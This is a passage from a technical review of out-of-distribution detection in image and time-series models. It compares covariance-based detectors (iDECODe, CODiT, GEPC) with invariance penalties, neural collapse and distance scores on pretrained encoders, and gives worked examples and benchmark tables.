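Suppose the inputs are numbers, the transformation changes their sign, and the output should change sign too. If the training data are −1, 0 and 1, the function f(x) = x + x²(x² − 1) satisfies this rule on all of them, because the second term is zero there. Its covariance error at x is 2x²|x² − 1|, which is about 0.5 at x = 1.1 and 24 at x = 2. The function f(x) = x has the same values on the training data, but its error is zero everywhere, so checking covariance would not flag any input as unfamiliar.

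Networks with built-in covariance resemble the second function. Cohen and Welling's rotated filters obey their rule for photographs, static and any other grid of pixels, so the covariance error cannot separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and a detector based on such a network needs a different score. *Group-Equivariant Poincaré Convolutional Networks* (2026) uses an "energy" score, which depends on the size of a classifier's raw outputs. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. An ordinary network reached an AUROC of 66.4%. A network that computes in curved (hyperbolic) space reached 80.7%, and a hyperbolic network with built-in covariance to quarter turns reached 82.9%, so most of the improvement came from the curved space.

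Learned symmetry depends on the data. Gruver and colleagues' classifiers were less covariant on medical images than on ordinary photographs, and *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that learned invariance becomes unreliable when the inputs change. But Kvinge and colleagues found that learned invariance partly carries over to unfamiliar images, so a loss of covariance may be only a weak sign that an input is unfamiliar. Better training could make it weaker still. In the 2023 experiments, penalizing the invariance error produced invariance that held even under severe changes to the inputs, which is desirable in a classifier but removes the signal that this kind of detector needs.

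### A limit on false alarms

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, built a detector on this idea. For each new input x, it draws n random transformations, measures the error for each and adds up the errors:

S(x) = Σᵢ L[ f(gᵢx), gᵢ′f(x) ],

where L is a measure of error. Using several transformations helps because an unfamiliar input may satisfy the rule for one of them by chance.

The detector then compares the sum with the sums for a calibration set, which consists of familiar inputs held out from training. The comparison gives a p-value:

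p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as S(x) + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1).

If 9 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new input's score, p = 10/1000 = 0.01. When the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so a p-value of 0.01 or less occurs 1% of the time. In general, a detector that flags inputs with p below ε raises a false alarm on a familiar input with probability at most ε.

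This limit assumes that the new input and the calibration inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. If the lighting has changed since calibration, harmless inputs may set off more alarms than the limit allows. The limit also doesn't guarantee that the detector will detect unfamiliar inputs, since a detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it.

How well this detection works depends on the choice of L. One option is to set g′ to the identity and compare a classifier's class probabilities before and after the transformation, which tests for invariance. When Kaur and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, detection was relatively poor. They point out that a classifier may give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for both versions of an unfamiliar image, which makes the error small. Untrained networks look invariant for the same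 reason.

For images, Kaur and colleagues used a network that receives the original and the transformed picture and predicts the transformation. Each transformation combined a change of scale, a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees and small shifts of the four corners. The error was the squared difference between the predicted and actual parameters. To fit this into the formula, they defined g′f(x) as the parameters of g, whatever x is. The image version is therefore closer to Golan and El-Yaniv's detector than to a strict test of covariance.

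### Where iDECODe works

The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. "Softmax confidence" is a classifier's highest class probability, and a low value is the sign of an unfamiliar image. Kaur and colleagues trained this classifier on the frozen representation of the network that iDECODe uses.

| Unfamiliar images | iDECODe, one transformation | iDECODe, five transformations | Softmax confidence |
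|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.9 | 95.7 | 87.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 96.9 | 99.98 | 83.5 |
| ImageNet | 82.2 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 79.5 | 86.0 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 83.1 |

Five transformations worked better than one on every dataset, but softmax confidence still did better on LSUN and CIFAR-100. With 20 transformations, iDECODe reached 79.9% on CIFAR-100. The photographs in CIFAR-100 are much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different classes, so a network that can recognise a quarter turn in one set can probably often do so in the other.

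The result for Places365 is suspiciously good. LSUN also consists of scenes, yet it was much harder to detect. A second detector, trained on house numbers, also reached 99.99% on Places365 but only about 86% on each of the other four datasets, including CIFAR-10. The Places365 images may have been resized or stored differently, like those in the faulty test sets that Tack and colleagues found.

iDECODe also had mixed results against CSI, Tack and colleagues' method. On one-class CIFAR-10, iDECODe averaged 91.2% and CSI 90.0% when both used the same type of network. On the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, iDECODe averaged 80.7% and CSI 89.6%.

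The best transformations also depend on the unfamiliar data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the combined transformations detected house numbers better than rotations did (95.7% against 92.4%), but rotations were better for LSUN (87.5% against 86.0%). Someone who doesn't know what the unfamiliar data will look like cannot use such results to choose transformations.

For sound recordings, Kaur and colleagues compared a classifier's outputs before and after a transformation, which tests learned invariance more directly than the image version does. They trained the classifier on recordings with short stretches of time or bands of frequency blanked out, then measured how much such changes altered its class probabilities. With 20 transformations, the detector was only modestly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 60.1%, compared with 55.3% for softmax confidence.

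iDECODe was better at detecting adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier fail. With five transformations, its AUROC was between 95.0% and 96.6% for four methods of attack on two classifiers. The attacks targeted those classifiers, not the network that iDECODe uses. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both.

### Detecting anomalies in time

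Successive frames of a video are not independent, so the limit on false alarms doesn't apply to them directly. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to windows of consecutive measurements, such as 16 video frames. Their network predicts which of four changes, if any, a window received: double speed, shuffling, reversal, or reversal of the second half only.

Checking covariance can reveal anomalies that no single frame shows. If a camera gets stuck, each frame looks normal, but the same picture repeats. A frozen clip stays the same when shuffled or reversed, so the network cannot identify which change was applied, and its error is large.

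To keep the calibration inputs independent, CODiT takes only one window from each calibration recording. It computes n p-values for a new window, each with a new random change and a new calibration set, and combines them with Fisher's method. If t is the product of the p-values, the combined value is

t Σᵢ (−ln t)ⁱ / i!, summed from i = 0 to n − 1.

Two p-values of 0.1 give t = 0.01 and a combined value of 0.01 × (1 + 4.61) ≈ 0.056, which is stronger evidence than either alone.

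Fisher's method requires independent p-values, and Kaur and colleagues' proof treats them as independent. But the p-values all describe the same window, so a familiar window that is difficult for the network may get several low ones. If five p-values were always equal, all five would be 0.1 or less for 10% of familiar windows. The combined value for those windows would be about 0.011 or less, which should happen only 1.1% of the time. In an experiment with five p-values per window, the false-alarm rate matched the chosen rate on average, so the dependence may have been weak there. The guarantee also requires new calibration sets for every window, which is impractical. Kaur and colleagues reused the same sets and acknowledge that this may raise the false-alarm rate over a sequence.

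On simulated driving videos, CODiT's AUROC was 99.7% for fog, 98.9% for night and 96.7% for snow. A competing method did slightly better on snow, at 97.5%. The researchers also tested CODiT on recordings of how people walk, using healthy people's recordings as the familiar data and frequency filters as the transformations. For windows of 16 measurements, it detected Huntington's disease with an AUROC of 94.2% and Parkinson's disease with 85.4%, compared with 77.0% and 74.1% for a simple baseline. For amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, the baseline did better, with 78.3% compared with CODiT's 68.6%. The walking data included only 16 healthy people, 5 of them in the test set, so these disease results are uncertain.

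### Transforming the representation

A covariant representation can also reduce the computation that detection requires. Many detectors average a network's predictions over transformed copies of an image, which normally means running the network once per copy. If g′ is known, the detector can run the network once and apply g′ to the result.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a network for this in 2023. Their loss was

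classification loss + α Σₐ ‖Mₐ(f(x)) − f(gₐx)‖² + β × spreading term.

For each type of transformation a, a learned map Mₐ predicts how the representation changes, using the transformation's parameters. The second term penalises errors in this prediction. The third term falls as the representations of different images move apart:

log Σᵢⱼ exp( −‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖² / τ ),

where τ is a constant. Bhardwaj and colleagues added it because the representations of images in the same class tended to collapse together, making the network more invariant, which the covariance penalty cannot prevent.

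For crops, ρ, the covariance error relative to the representation's movement, fell from 0.98 with ordinary training to 0.47. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, at 74.96% compared with 75.17%. The exact settings are unclear, because Bhardwaj and colleagues give α = 0.1 for this network, but their table of experiments with different settings lists a ρ of 0.98 at that value. At α = 1, the table lists 0.65 for crops and 0.47 for colour changes.

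They then tested whether the network could separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from copies with added noise, blur, fog or other corruption. From each representation, they generated up to 60 cropped versions with the learned map, averaged the resulting class outputs and took the highest class probability as the confidence. They treated low confidence as a sign of corruption. At medium severity, the covariant network detected 12 of the 15 types of corruption better than the ordinary one, as measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is not comparable with the AUROC.

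In the examples Bhardwaj and colleagues describe, adding more crops steadily improved the covariant network's detection but had almost no effect on the ordinary network's. This makes sense because the maps fitted to the ordinary network predicted the effect of cropping hardly better than assuming no change. They estimate that transforming representations was nearly 50 times faster than transforming images. Transforming images generally gave better detection, and the covariant network also outperformed the ordinary one with that method.

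This detector never computes a covariance error for the new image. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of covariance, because the spreading term could have improved detection by itself. The researchers didn't test detection with that term alone, but they tested how well the representation transferred to other datasets. On photographs of flowers, linear evaluation gave 84.4% for ordinary training, 87.2% for the full loss and 88.8% for the spreading term without the covariance penalty. That last network transferred best even though it had almost no measurable covariance (ρ was still about 0.98), but its accuracy on ImageNet was lower (72.5%).

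### Testing the score field of a diffusion model

Fitting g′ is unnecessary if theory determines it. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, found such a case in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. From a diffusion model's estimate of the noise, one can compute its *score field*,

s(x) = ∇ log p(x),

where p is the probability density of noisy images. At each x, the field gives the direction in which the density rises fastest. (This "score" is a different quantity from a detector's score.)

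Suppose that a rotation g leaves the distribution unchanged, so that log p(gx) = log p(x). Differentiating both sides gives g⁻¹s(gx) = s(x), or

s(gx) = g s(x).

The score field is then covariant, and g′ is the rotation itself. The converse also holds: if the field is covariant, the distribution is unchanged by the rotation. GEPC measures the violation of this rule,

R(x, g) = ‖g⁻¹s(gx) − s(x)‖².

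In the main experiments, Rouzoumka and colleagues added noise to each image at two levels and averaged R over seven transformations: no change, two reflections, a quarter turn, a half turn, and two one-pixel shifts. They divided the result by the squared size of the field, for much the same reason that ρ is a ratio. The method needs no further training and runs the diffusion model 16 times per image.

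A normal distribution shows what R can detect that the size of the field cannot. Let p = N(μ, σ²I) in d dimensions, so that s(x) = −(x − μ)/σ², and let g change the sign of x. Then

g⁻¹s(gx) − s(x) = −(x + μ)/σ² + (x − μ)/σ² = −2μ/σ².

So R = 4‖μ‖²/σ⁴. R is zero for the identity, so averaging the two values gives 2‖μ‖²/σ⁴. With σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 3, the average is 18, while for a distribution centred on zero it is 0. The average squared size of the field is d/σ² in both cases.

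The example gives each distribution its own score field, but a detector has only the field it learned from its training data. If the familiar data follow N(0, σ²I) and the network learns their field exactly, then s(x) = −x/σ². This field is covariant at every x, so R is zero for unfamiliar inputs too. As with the functions of one number, detection depends on the network's errors away from its training data.

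The bounds that Rouzoumka and colleagues derive take these mistakes into account. Let B(p) be the average of R for the exact score field of a distribution p, and let E(p) be the same average for the network's error, the difference between its field and the exact one. For unfamiliar inputs from p, the average residual is at least

(√B(p) − √E(p))².

For familiar inputs from q, the average residual is at most 2B(q) plus four times the sum of the network's mean squared errors on the original and transformed inputs. The average residuals for p and q must differ if the lower bound for p exceeds the upper bound for q. In the normal example, the exactly covariant network has E = B = 18 on the unfamiliar data, so the lower bound is zero.

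The claim that R must grow with the distance d from the diffusion model's training data remains unproven. A second lower bound is meant to prove it, but the bound contains the factor m − L, where m and L are minimum and maximum rates at which the field changes with distance. Since m cannot exceed L, this factor is never positive, and the step in the proof that squares it is invalid. The field s(x, y) = (−x, −2y), with the training data at the origin, is a counterexample to the bound. It is exactly covariant under a half turn, so R is zero, but with m = 1 and L = 2 the formula implies that R is at least d².

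### When familiar images have the larger error

Rouzoumka and colleagues tested GEPC on nine pairs of datasets, using one diffusion model trained on CelebA, a set of face photographs. GEPC's average AUROC was 90.8%. Two earlier methods that used a model trained on the same faces averaged 92.8% and 91.8%. They used 10 runs of the model per image, while GEPC used 16.

GEPC estimates from familiar images how common each value of R is and flags images with uncommon values, whether large or small. The table compares the AUROC of this calibrated score with that of the raw residual, for which only large values count as unfamiliar.

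| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Raw residual | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 13.6 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 87.9 |
| House numbers | Faces | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 91.8 | 89.4 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 99.96 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.02 | 99.98 |
| Faces | CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 99.95 |

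In four of the nine pairs, the raw AUROC is far below 50%, so the covariance error was usually smaller on the unfamiliar images. When faces were the familiar data, almost every face had a larger error than almost every unfamiliar image. The diffusion model had been trained on faces, so by the method's rationale they should have had the smaller errors. A likely reason is that faces are nearly always upright. Rotating them changes their distribution, so their exact score field is not covariant under rotation. The almost perfect calibrated results for faces show that faces have a distinctive covariance error, but not that covariance fails on unfamiliar images.

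Radar images of the sea suit the theory better, because open water looks much the same when rotated or mirrored. Rouzoumka and colleagues treated patches of empty sea as familiar and patches with ships or their wakes as unfamiliar. They used a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs, without adapting it to radar. The AUROC was 85.3% when the ships came from the same dataset as the empty sea, and 100% when they came from a different one. The 100% may partly reflect other differences between the datasets, since they did not test empty sea from the second one. For ships from the same dataset, they also report a false-alarm rate of zero at a detection rate of 95%. That would imply an AUROC of at least 95%, so either that rate or the 85.3% must be wrong.

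The method can also map the error across an image. On the radar patches, the error was low over open water and high around ships and wakes, which could help an operator find the object that caused an alarm.

### Opposite requirements

GEPC's theory requires transformations that leave the distribution of familiar data unchanged, whereas rotation prediction, including the version in iDECODe, requires transformations that alter it. A sea patch rotated by 90 degrees is still a typical sea patch, so the exact score field rotates with the image, but a network can't predict the rotation better than chance. If a cat photograph is rotated by 90 degrees, the result is unusual enough for a network to predict the rotation, but the exact score field is no longer covariant. For cat photographs, mirroring suits GEPC but would be a poor choice for a prediction task.

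Calibration makes GEPC's requirement less strict, as the results for faces show, because familiar images can violate covariance as long as their errors fall in a characteristic range. Rotation prediction has no similar remedy. The test for preferred poses by Lawrence and colleagues can help choose between the two methods. Rotation prediction is possible if a network can tell randomly turned familiar images from unturned ones, while rotation suits GEPC if the network's accuracy stays at 50%.

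## Where invariance gives better detection

When a hospital buys a new slide scanner, every image of healthy tissue looks slightly different from those its tumour detector was trained on. The detector should ignore this difference but still notice a tumour. Researchers separate an image's content (what it shows) from its style, which includes lighting, staining, camera and background. They call new content a "semantic shift". Papers on detection often call new style a "covariate shift", a term with a broader meaning in statistics.

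Suppose the camera over the conveyor belt measures only the shape and brightness of each part, and both follow N(0, 1) for familiar parts. A detector flags a part if the squared length of these two numbers exceeds 9.21, which happens for 1% of familiar parts. Then a stronger lamp raises the brightness of every part by three standard deviations. The detector now flags about 55% of the good parts. A detector that uses only the shape still flags 1%.

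If the purpose is to notice changes in the lamp, the ranking reverses. The detector that registers brightness flags more than half of the parts, while the invariant one gives no sign of the change. Which property is better therefore depends on which changes should count as unfamiliar. This cannot be determined from the training data, because under a single lamp, brightness is as regular as shape.

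Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, built a detector for changes in image style, such as noise or contrast, because these can mean that a camera is failing. They blur each image slightly to get its coarse content, then subtract the blurred image from the original to leave the fine detail. Their network learns how probable the detail is given the coarse image, so a familiar scene photographed by a noisier sensor counts as unfamiliar. They avoid ordinary encoders, which tend to smooth out this detail. Their formal definition of covariate shift requires the distribution of coarse images to stay the same. A stronger lamp would change that distribution, so the definition fits changes in noise better than changes in lighting.

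### Training a detector to ignore the style

Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the hospital's problem in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* and illustrated it with three-coordinate points. In normal points, x₁ and x₂ are equal and lie between 0 and 1. The third coordinate, x₃, represents the environment and is 0 throughout training. An encoder that keeps all three coordinates gives the normal point (1, 1, 1) a representation unlike any in training, so a detector may flag it. An encoder that keeps only x₁ gives this point and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) the same value. An encoder that keeps x₁ and x₂ removes the environment but still allows a detector to identify the anomaly, because its x₁ and x₂ differ.

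In Carvalho and colleagues' causal model, the environment affects an image's style but not the features that make it normal or anomalous. A representation is invariant if switching the environment alone would not change its distribution. Nobody can run this experiment on past patients, so they derive a condition that can be tested on data, which is that an invariant representation must be statistically independent of the environment. If a hidden common cause links the environment to whether an image is anomalous, for example because sicker patients go to certain hospitals, the independence must hold separately among normal images and among anomalies.

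Their penalty, which they add to a detector's usual training loss, is

Σ MMD( p(Z | normal, e), p(Z | normal, e′) ),

summed over pairs of environments e and e′, where Z is the representation. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, maps two sets of samples into a space of many features and measures the distance between their averages. The penalty covers only normal images because the training data contain no others. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that this is enough if being an anomaly does not itself alter the style.

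This requirement is weaker than f(gx) = f(x) because it compares whole collections of images. Suppose one hospital's images have the representations −1 and 1 equally often, and the other hospital's equipment swaps the two values. The two collections of representations match exactly, so the penalty is zero, even though every image's representation changes.

The penalty requires a label for each image's environment. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) also requires someone to name the nuisance attribute in advance. It fine-tunes a pretrained network for detection and adds a loss term that separates that attribute from the rest of the representation, so the detector can ignore it.

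Carvalho and colleagues added their penalty to six detectors, including *Red PANDA* and CSI. Of the other four, STFPM and Reverse Distillation train one network to imitate another, while CFA and MeanShift adapt a pretrained network. In one test, the familiar data were images of tumour-free lymph-node tissue from three hospitals, and the detectors had to find tumours in images from two others. In the second test, water birds were familiar and land birds were anomalies. Of the 3,682 training pictures, 3,498 showed a water bird against a land background, but all the test pictures had water backgrounds. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the two new hospitals in the tissue test.

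| Detector | New hospitals | With penalty | New background | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 75.3 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 69.8 |
| Reverse Distillation | 70.9 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 72.3 |
| CFA | 60.1 | 60.3 | 70.5 | 75.9 |
| MeanShift | 71.5 | 73.9 | 62.9 | 72.6 |
| CSI | 55.6 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 67.4 |
| *Red PANDA* | 69.6 | 76.1 | 69.1 | 72.1 |

The penalty raised every figure, though CFA barely improved in the new hospitals. The gains were larger for the birds, where the background was an easy shortcut. Without the penalty, CSI was the weakest detector on tissue. Training on rotation may have hurt it there, as it did on textures, because tissue has no upright orientation. But CSI also lacks the pretraining that some of the other detectors have.

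Carvalho and colleagues tested five of the detectors on pictures of clothing with changed hue, texture, lightness and position. When all four were changed, the invariance penalty raised MeanShift's AUROC from 64.3% to 70.3% and also improved the other four detectors. On unchanged pictures, however, it made three of the five slightly worse.

Too much weight on the penalty can ruin a detector, because an encoder that gives every input the same output has a penalty of zero. Carvalho and colleagues demonstrated this with the digits 4 and 9 on three background colours. Without the penalty, the representations separated by colour. At a weight of 5, the colours overlapped but the digits stayed separate. At a weight of 150, the digits overlapped too, an extreme case of the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues found in classifiers. Detection improved as the weight increased and then declined,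 but someone who has only normal images cannot measure which weight is best.

### When a class shrinks to a point

Ordinary classifiers can develop a far broader invariance without any such penalty. As training continues, the representations of all training images in a class tend to converge on the class mean. The class means also move until they are equally far apart, so three classes form an equilateral triangle. This is called *neural collapse*. A fully collapsed network gives every training picture of a cat the same representation, whatever the pose, breed, lighting or background.

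Collapse is therefore invariance to everything that varies within a class, rather than to a chosen transformation, so the labels determine what the network ignores. If "upright cat" and "upside-down cat" were separate classes, the same training would make the network register a half turn.

Collapse might help detection by making the representations of familiar images compact, which Yousef and colleagues also aimed to do. But a network that discards the differences among cats may not keep the features it needs to tell apart classes it has never seen.

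Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tested both effects. They trained three types of classifier on 100 ImageNet classes and divided each network into an encoder followed by a projector. In the encoder, a penalty pushed each representation away from its nearest neighbour to prevent collapse. The projector had two layers with fixed weights designed to promote collapse.

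They then measured detection and generalisation on eight other datasets. "Missed" in the table is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. "Error on new classes" is the error of a classifier trained on the frozen representation to recognise the other datasets' classes. The collapse score compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, so a lower score means stronger collapse.

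| Network and part | Collapse score | Missed (%) | Error on new classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6 | 41.9 |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2 | 47.7 |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9 | 52.6 |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 83.2 | 63.5 |

In all three networks, the more collapsed part was better at detection and worse at generalisation. Across the layers of VGG17, the degree of collapse correlated positively with detection (0.77) and negatively with generalisation (−0.60). Harun and colleagues conclude that one representation cannot do both tasks well and that a network should use different layers for them.

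The two parts differ in depth as well as in collapse, so some other comparisons are better tests of the cause. When Harun and colleagues replaced the fixed projector in VGG17 with a trainable one, collapse weakened and the share of unfamiliar images missed rose from 65.1% to 74.0%. But a projector with one fixed layer instead of two had slightly stronger collapse (0.375 compared with 0.393), yet missed 87.4%. ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, had stronger collapse under ordinary training than under the new method (2.47 compared with 2.75), but it also missed more unfamiliar images (90.2% compared with 83.2%). Collapse seems to help, but its degree alone does not predict how well a network detects unfamiliar images.

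### Directions that a classifier throws away

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion using narrower training data. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, they trained classifiers on eight datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as tissue samples, satellite pictures or yoga poses. The features that distinguish such a dataset from other images are the same in every class. All tissue samples have similar colours and textures, for example, so these features do not help a classifier tell one tissue from another.

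Suppose a linear classifier takes the input (y, s), where y is −1 or 1 and determines the class, and s is a small random number unrelated to the class. If training penalizes large weights, the classifier learns to use y and give s no weight. It then represents (1, 50) the same way as (1, 0), even though (1, 50) is unlike anything in the training data.

Trained networks came close to this. Yang and colleagues measured the "effective rank", which is roughly the number of directions that carry a representation's variance. For six of the eight datasets, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the representation had 2,048 dimensions. The networks kept many more directions for the other two datasets, photographs of rocks and of rubbish, whose classes are visually varied.

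They then tested two kinds of unfamiliar image: images from a different domain, such as a house number shown to a tissue classifier, and images from held-out classes in the same domain. The table gives the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags as unfamiliar when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so the figures are not comparable with those of Harun and colleagues. All the detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the familiar images relative to their spread in each direction. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained on a large, varied collection of unlabeled images.

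| Network | False alarms, new domain (%) | False alarms, new class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1 | 81.2 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the dataset | 22.3 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training | 32.0 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, guided by DINOv2 | 13.9 | 59.1 |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on one kind of image made it much worse at detecting other kinds, but better at detecting new classes of the same kind. Supervised contrastive training, which pulls the representations of each class together, did worse than ordinary training on both tasks. With a nearest-neighbour score, however, it improved the detection of new classes.

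The last row shows Yang and colleagues' remedy. They took DINOv2's representation of each training image, removed the directions that separate the class means, and trained the ResNet-50 to predict both the class and what was left of the representation. The network therefore had to keep directions that it could have discarded if trained on the labels alone. After training, it no longer needed DINOv2.

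Their theory is less conclusive than these measurements. They prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs both vary little outside the class directions, the two groups' scores differ little in absolute terms, but a tiny difference may still be detectable after rescaling. The measurements suggest that some usable difference remains. In nearly all of their tests, unfamiliar images varied more outside the class directions than familiar ones did, and the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales directions, gave fewer false alarms in new domains than a nearest-neighbour score (25.6% compared with 35.0%).

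The two studies are compatible because their data differ. Harun and colleagues' 100 ImageNet classes cover many kinds of scene, so telling them apart requires varied features. In a narrow dataset, predicting the labels requires so few features that collapse removes the ones that would distinguish an image from outside the dataset. In both cases, invariance helps detection only if the network doesn't discard the features that make an input unfamiliar.

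### Learning what stays constant

Instead of deciding in advance what a detector should ignore, one can look for quantities that stay constant across the familiar data and flag inputs that violate them. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call such quantities "invariants", but they are constant across the training set, not under a transformation. Each is a function g of the representation z that is close to zero for all training images without being zero everywhere. The detector's score is

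S(z) = Σₖ gₖ(z)² / eₖ,

where eₖ is the average of gₖ² over the training data. Dividing by eₖ gives the most weight to the quantities that vary least.

For example, suppose the familiar points lie near the circle of radius 5, and let g be the distance from the origin minus 5. If g is typically about 0.1 in size, e = 0.01. The point (3, 4.5) has length 5.41 and scores about 0.41²/0.01 ≈ 17, while (−4, 3) lies on the circle and scores 0. If the familiar points were all close to (3, 4) instead, their direction would be nearly constant too, and (−4, 3) would violate that constraint. Such a detector therefore ignores rotation if the familiar data contain all rotations, and registers it if they all share one orientation.

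Doorenbos and colleagues tested this idea with image classes. If the training data contain only one class, the class is a constant, and an image of another class violates it. As they added classes to the training data, their detector flagged fewer images from the remaining classes, as it should, but continued to flag most images that looked very different. The method cannot distinguish the constants that matter from those that don't. If every training image comes from one scanner, the scanner's style is also a constant, and images from a new scanner violate it.

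If the functions g are linear, apart from a constant term, the best ones are the directions in which the training data vary least, and the score becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the mean of the familiar representations and Σ their covariance matrix (in the statistical sense). If the familiar data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, independently, a step of length 1 from the mean counts as 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second.

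Linear functions cannot describe the circle, so Doorenbos and colleagues trained a network to find nonlinear functions that stay constant across the data. A network could do this trivially by mapping every input to zero, so they built theirs only from rotations and steps that shift some coordinates by an amount computed from the others. These operations preserve volume, which prevents the network from mapping every input to the same point.

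On a benchmark of 73 image experiments, the method averaged an AUROC of 87.9%, against 86.5% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same pretrained network. About half of this small gain came from adding a nearest-neighbour score. The gain was much larger on six tables of measurements, where the method scored 93.5% against 82.9%. Doorenbos and colleagues infer that the constants in a deep network's features are already close to linear. On photographs of industrial products with defects, the Mahalanobis distance scored higher, at 91.3% against 85.8%.

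### Distance scores on large pretrained networks

Since 2025, some of the best results have come from applying simple scores of this kind to large pretrained networks. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 ImageNet classifiers with a version that measures the distance to the nearest class mean. Detection varied widely between networks of similar accuracy. They traced this to the lengths of the representations, which varied far more than the method assumes. In the affected networks, images with short representations received low anomaly scores whether they were familiar or not, so even plain black images could pass as familiar.

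They divide every representation by its length before computing the distance. With a detector that accepts 95% of familiar images, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images missed from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the 44 networks. The best network missed 17.7%. Dividing by the length makes the score invariant to any rescaling of the representation. CSI's score multiplies by the length instead, so whether a detector should ignore length depends on the network's training.

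Several groups have since reported strong results without training on the familiar classes. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (October 2025) compared six pretrained encoders.

 

DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour score beat the others by a wide margin. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four unfamiliar datasets. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports this, and it agrees with Yang and colleagues' results for new domains. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied the Mahalanobis distance without class labels to frozen encoders. Over nine pairs of datasets, the average AUROC was 97.5% for a medium-sized DINOv2, 99.0% for its successor DINOv3 at the same size,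 and 99.4% for a larger DINOv3. On the pair where DINOv2 did worst, the AUROC rose from 82.9% to 99.0% with the medium-sized DINOv3.

No single score is best for every network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned transformers. In the strongly collapsed convolutional networks, scores based on class means and decision boundaries did well, especially for very unfamiliar images. In the transformers, which had collapsed much less, the leading scores measured the part of a representation that lies outside the main directions of the familiar data, which is a test of near-constants. On ImageNet, Müller and Hein's score ranked first most often, in 34% of cases.

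Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used measurements of collapse to choose scores for a new network. This method worked when they moved from one type of convolutional network to another, but on 47 ImageNet models it did no better than a random shortlist of the same size. They caution that the link between collapse and the best score may not be causal.

### Does the choice still matter?

The choice between invariance and covariance now matters little for telling one dataset from another. A frozen encoder already reaches an average AUROC of 99.4%, so training on rotations can improve detection very little. Such encoders keep enough varied information for a distance score to work, even though they were not designed to be covariant.

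Frozen DINOv2 did poorly, however, on new classes within a narrow domain, raising false alarms on 81% of familiar images. Even the best Mahalanobis detector in Yang and colleagues' comparison raised them on 59%. The encoder registers many differences between two tissue samples, but a distance score cannot separate the differences that distinguish tissue types from those that don't. As in the example with 99 irrelevant coordinates, invariance to the irrelevant differences would help.

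Using a larger network also does not settle whether a detector should flag images from a new scanner. Most benchmarks count every image from another dataset as unfamiliar, so they reward sensitivity to style and rarely penalise a detector for flagging familiar content in a new style. The sensitivity that lets frozen DINOv2 recognise a foreign domain could also make it flag healthy tissue from a new hospital, although Yang and colleagues did not test this. MeanShift and CFA also start from pretrained networks, and Carvalho and colleagues' penalty still improved both when the background changed.

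When the network is frozen, the scoring method determines which differences count, whether by dividing the representation by its length, rescaling each direction or dropping some directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that keeping only the main directions of the familiar data improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, even though Doorenbos and colleagues' method relies on the dropped directions, along which the familiar data barely vary. Scoring can discard information but can't restore what the network has dropped, so a representation that keeps style in a known and separable form is safer when nobody knows in advance which changes will matter.

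## Training one network to have both properties

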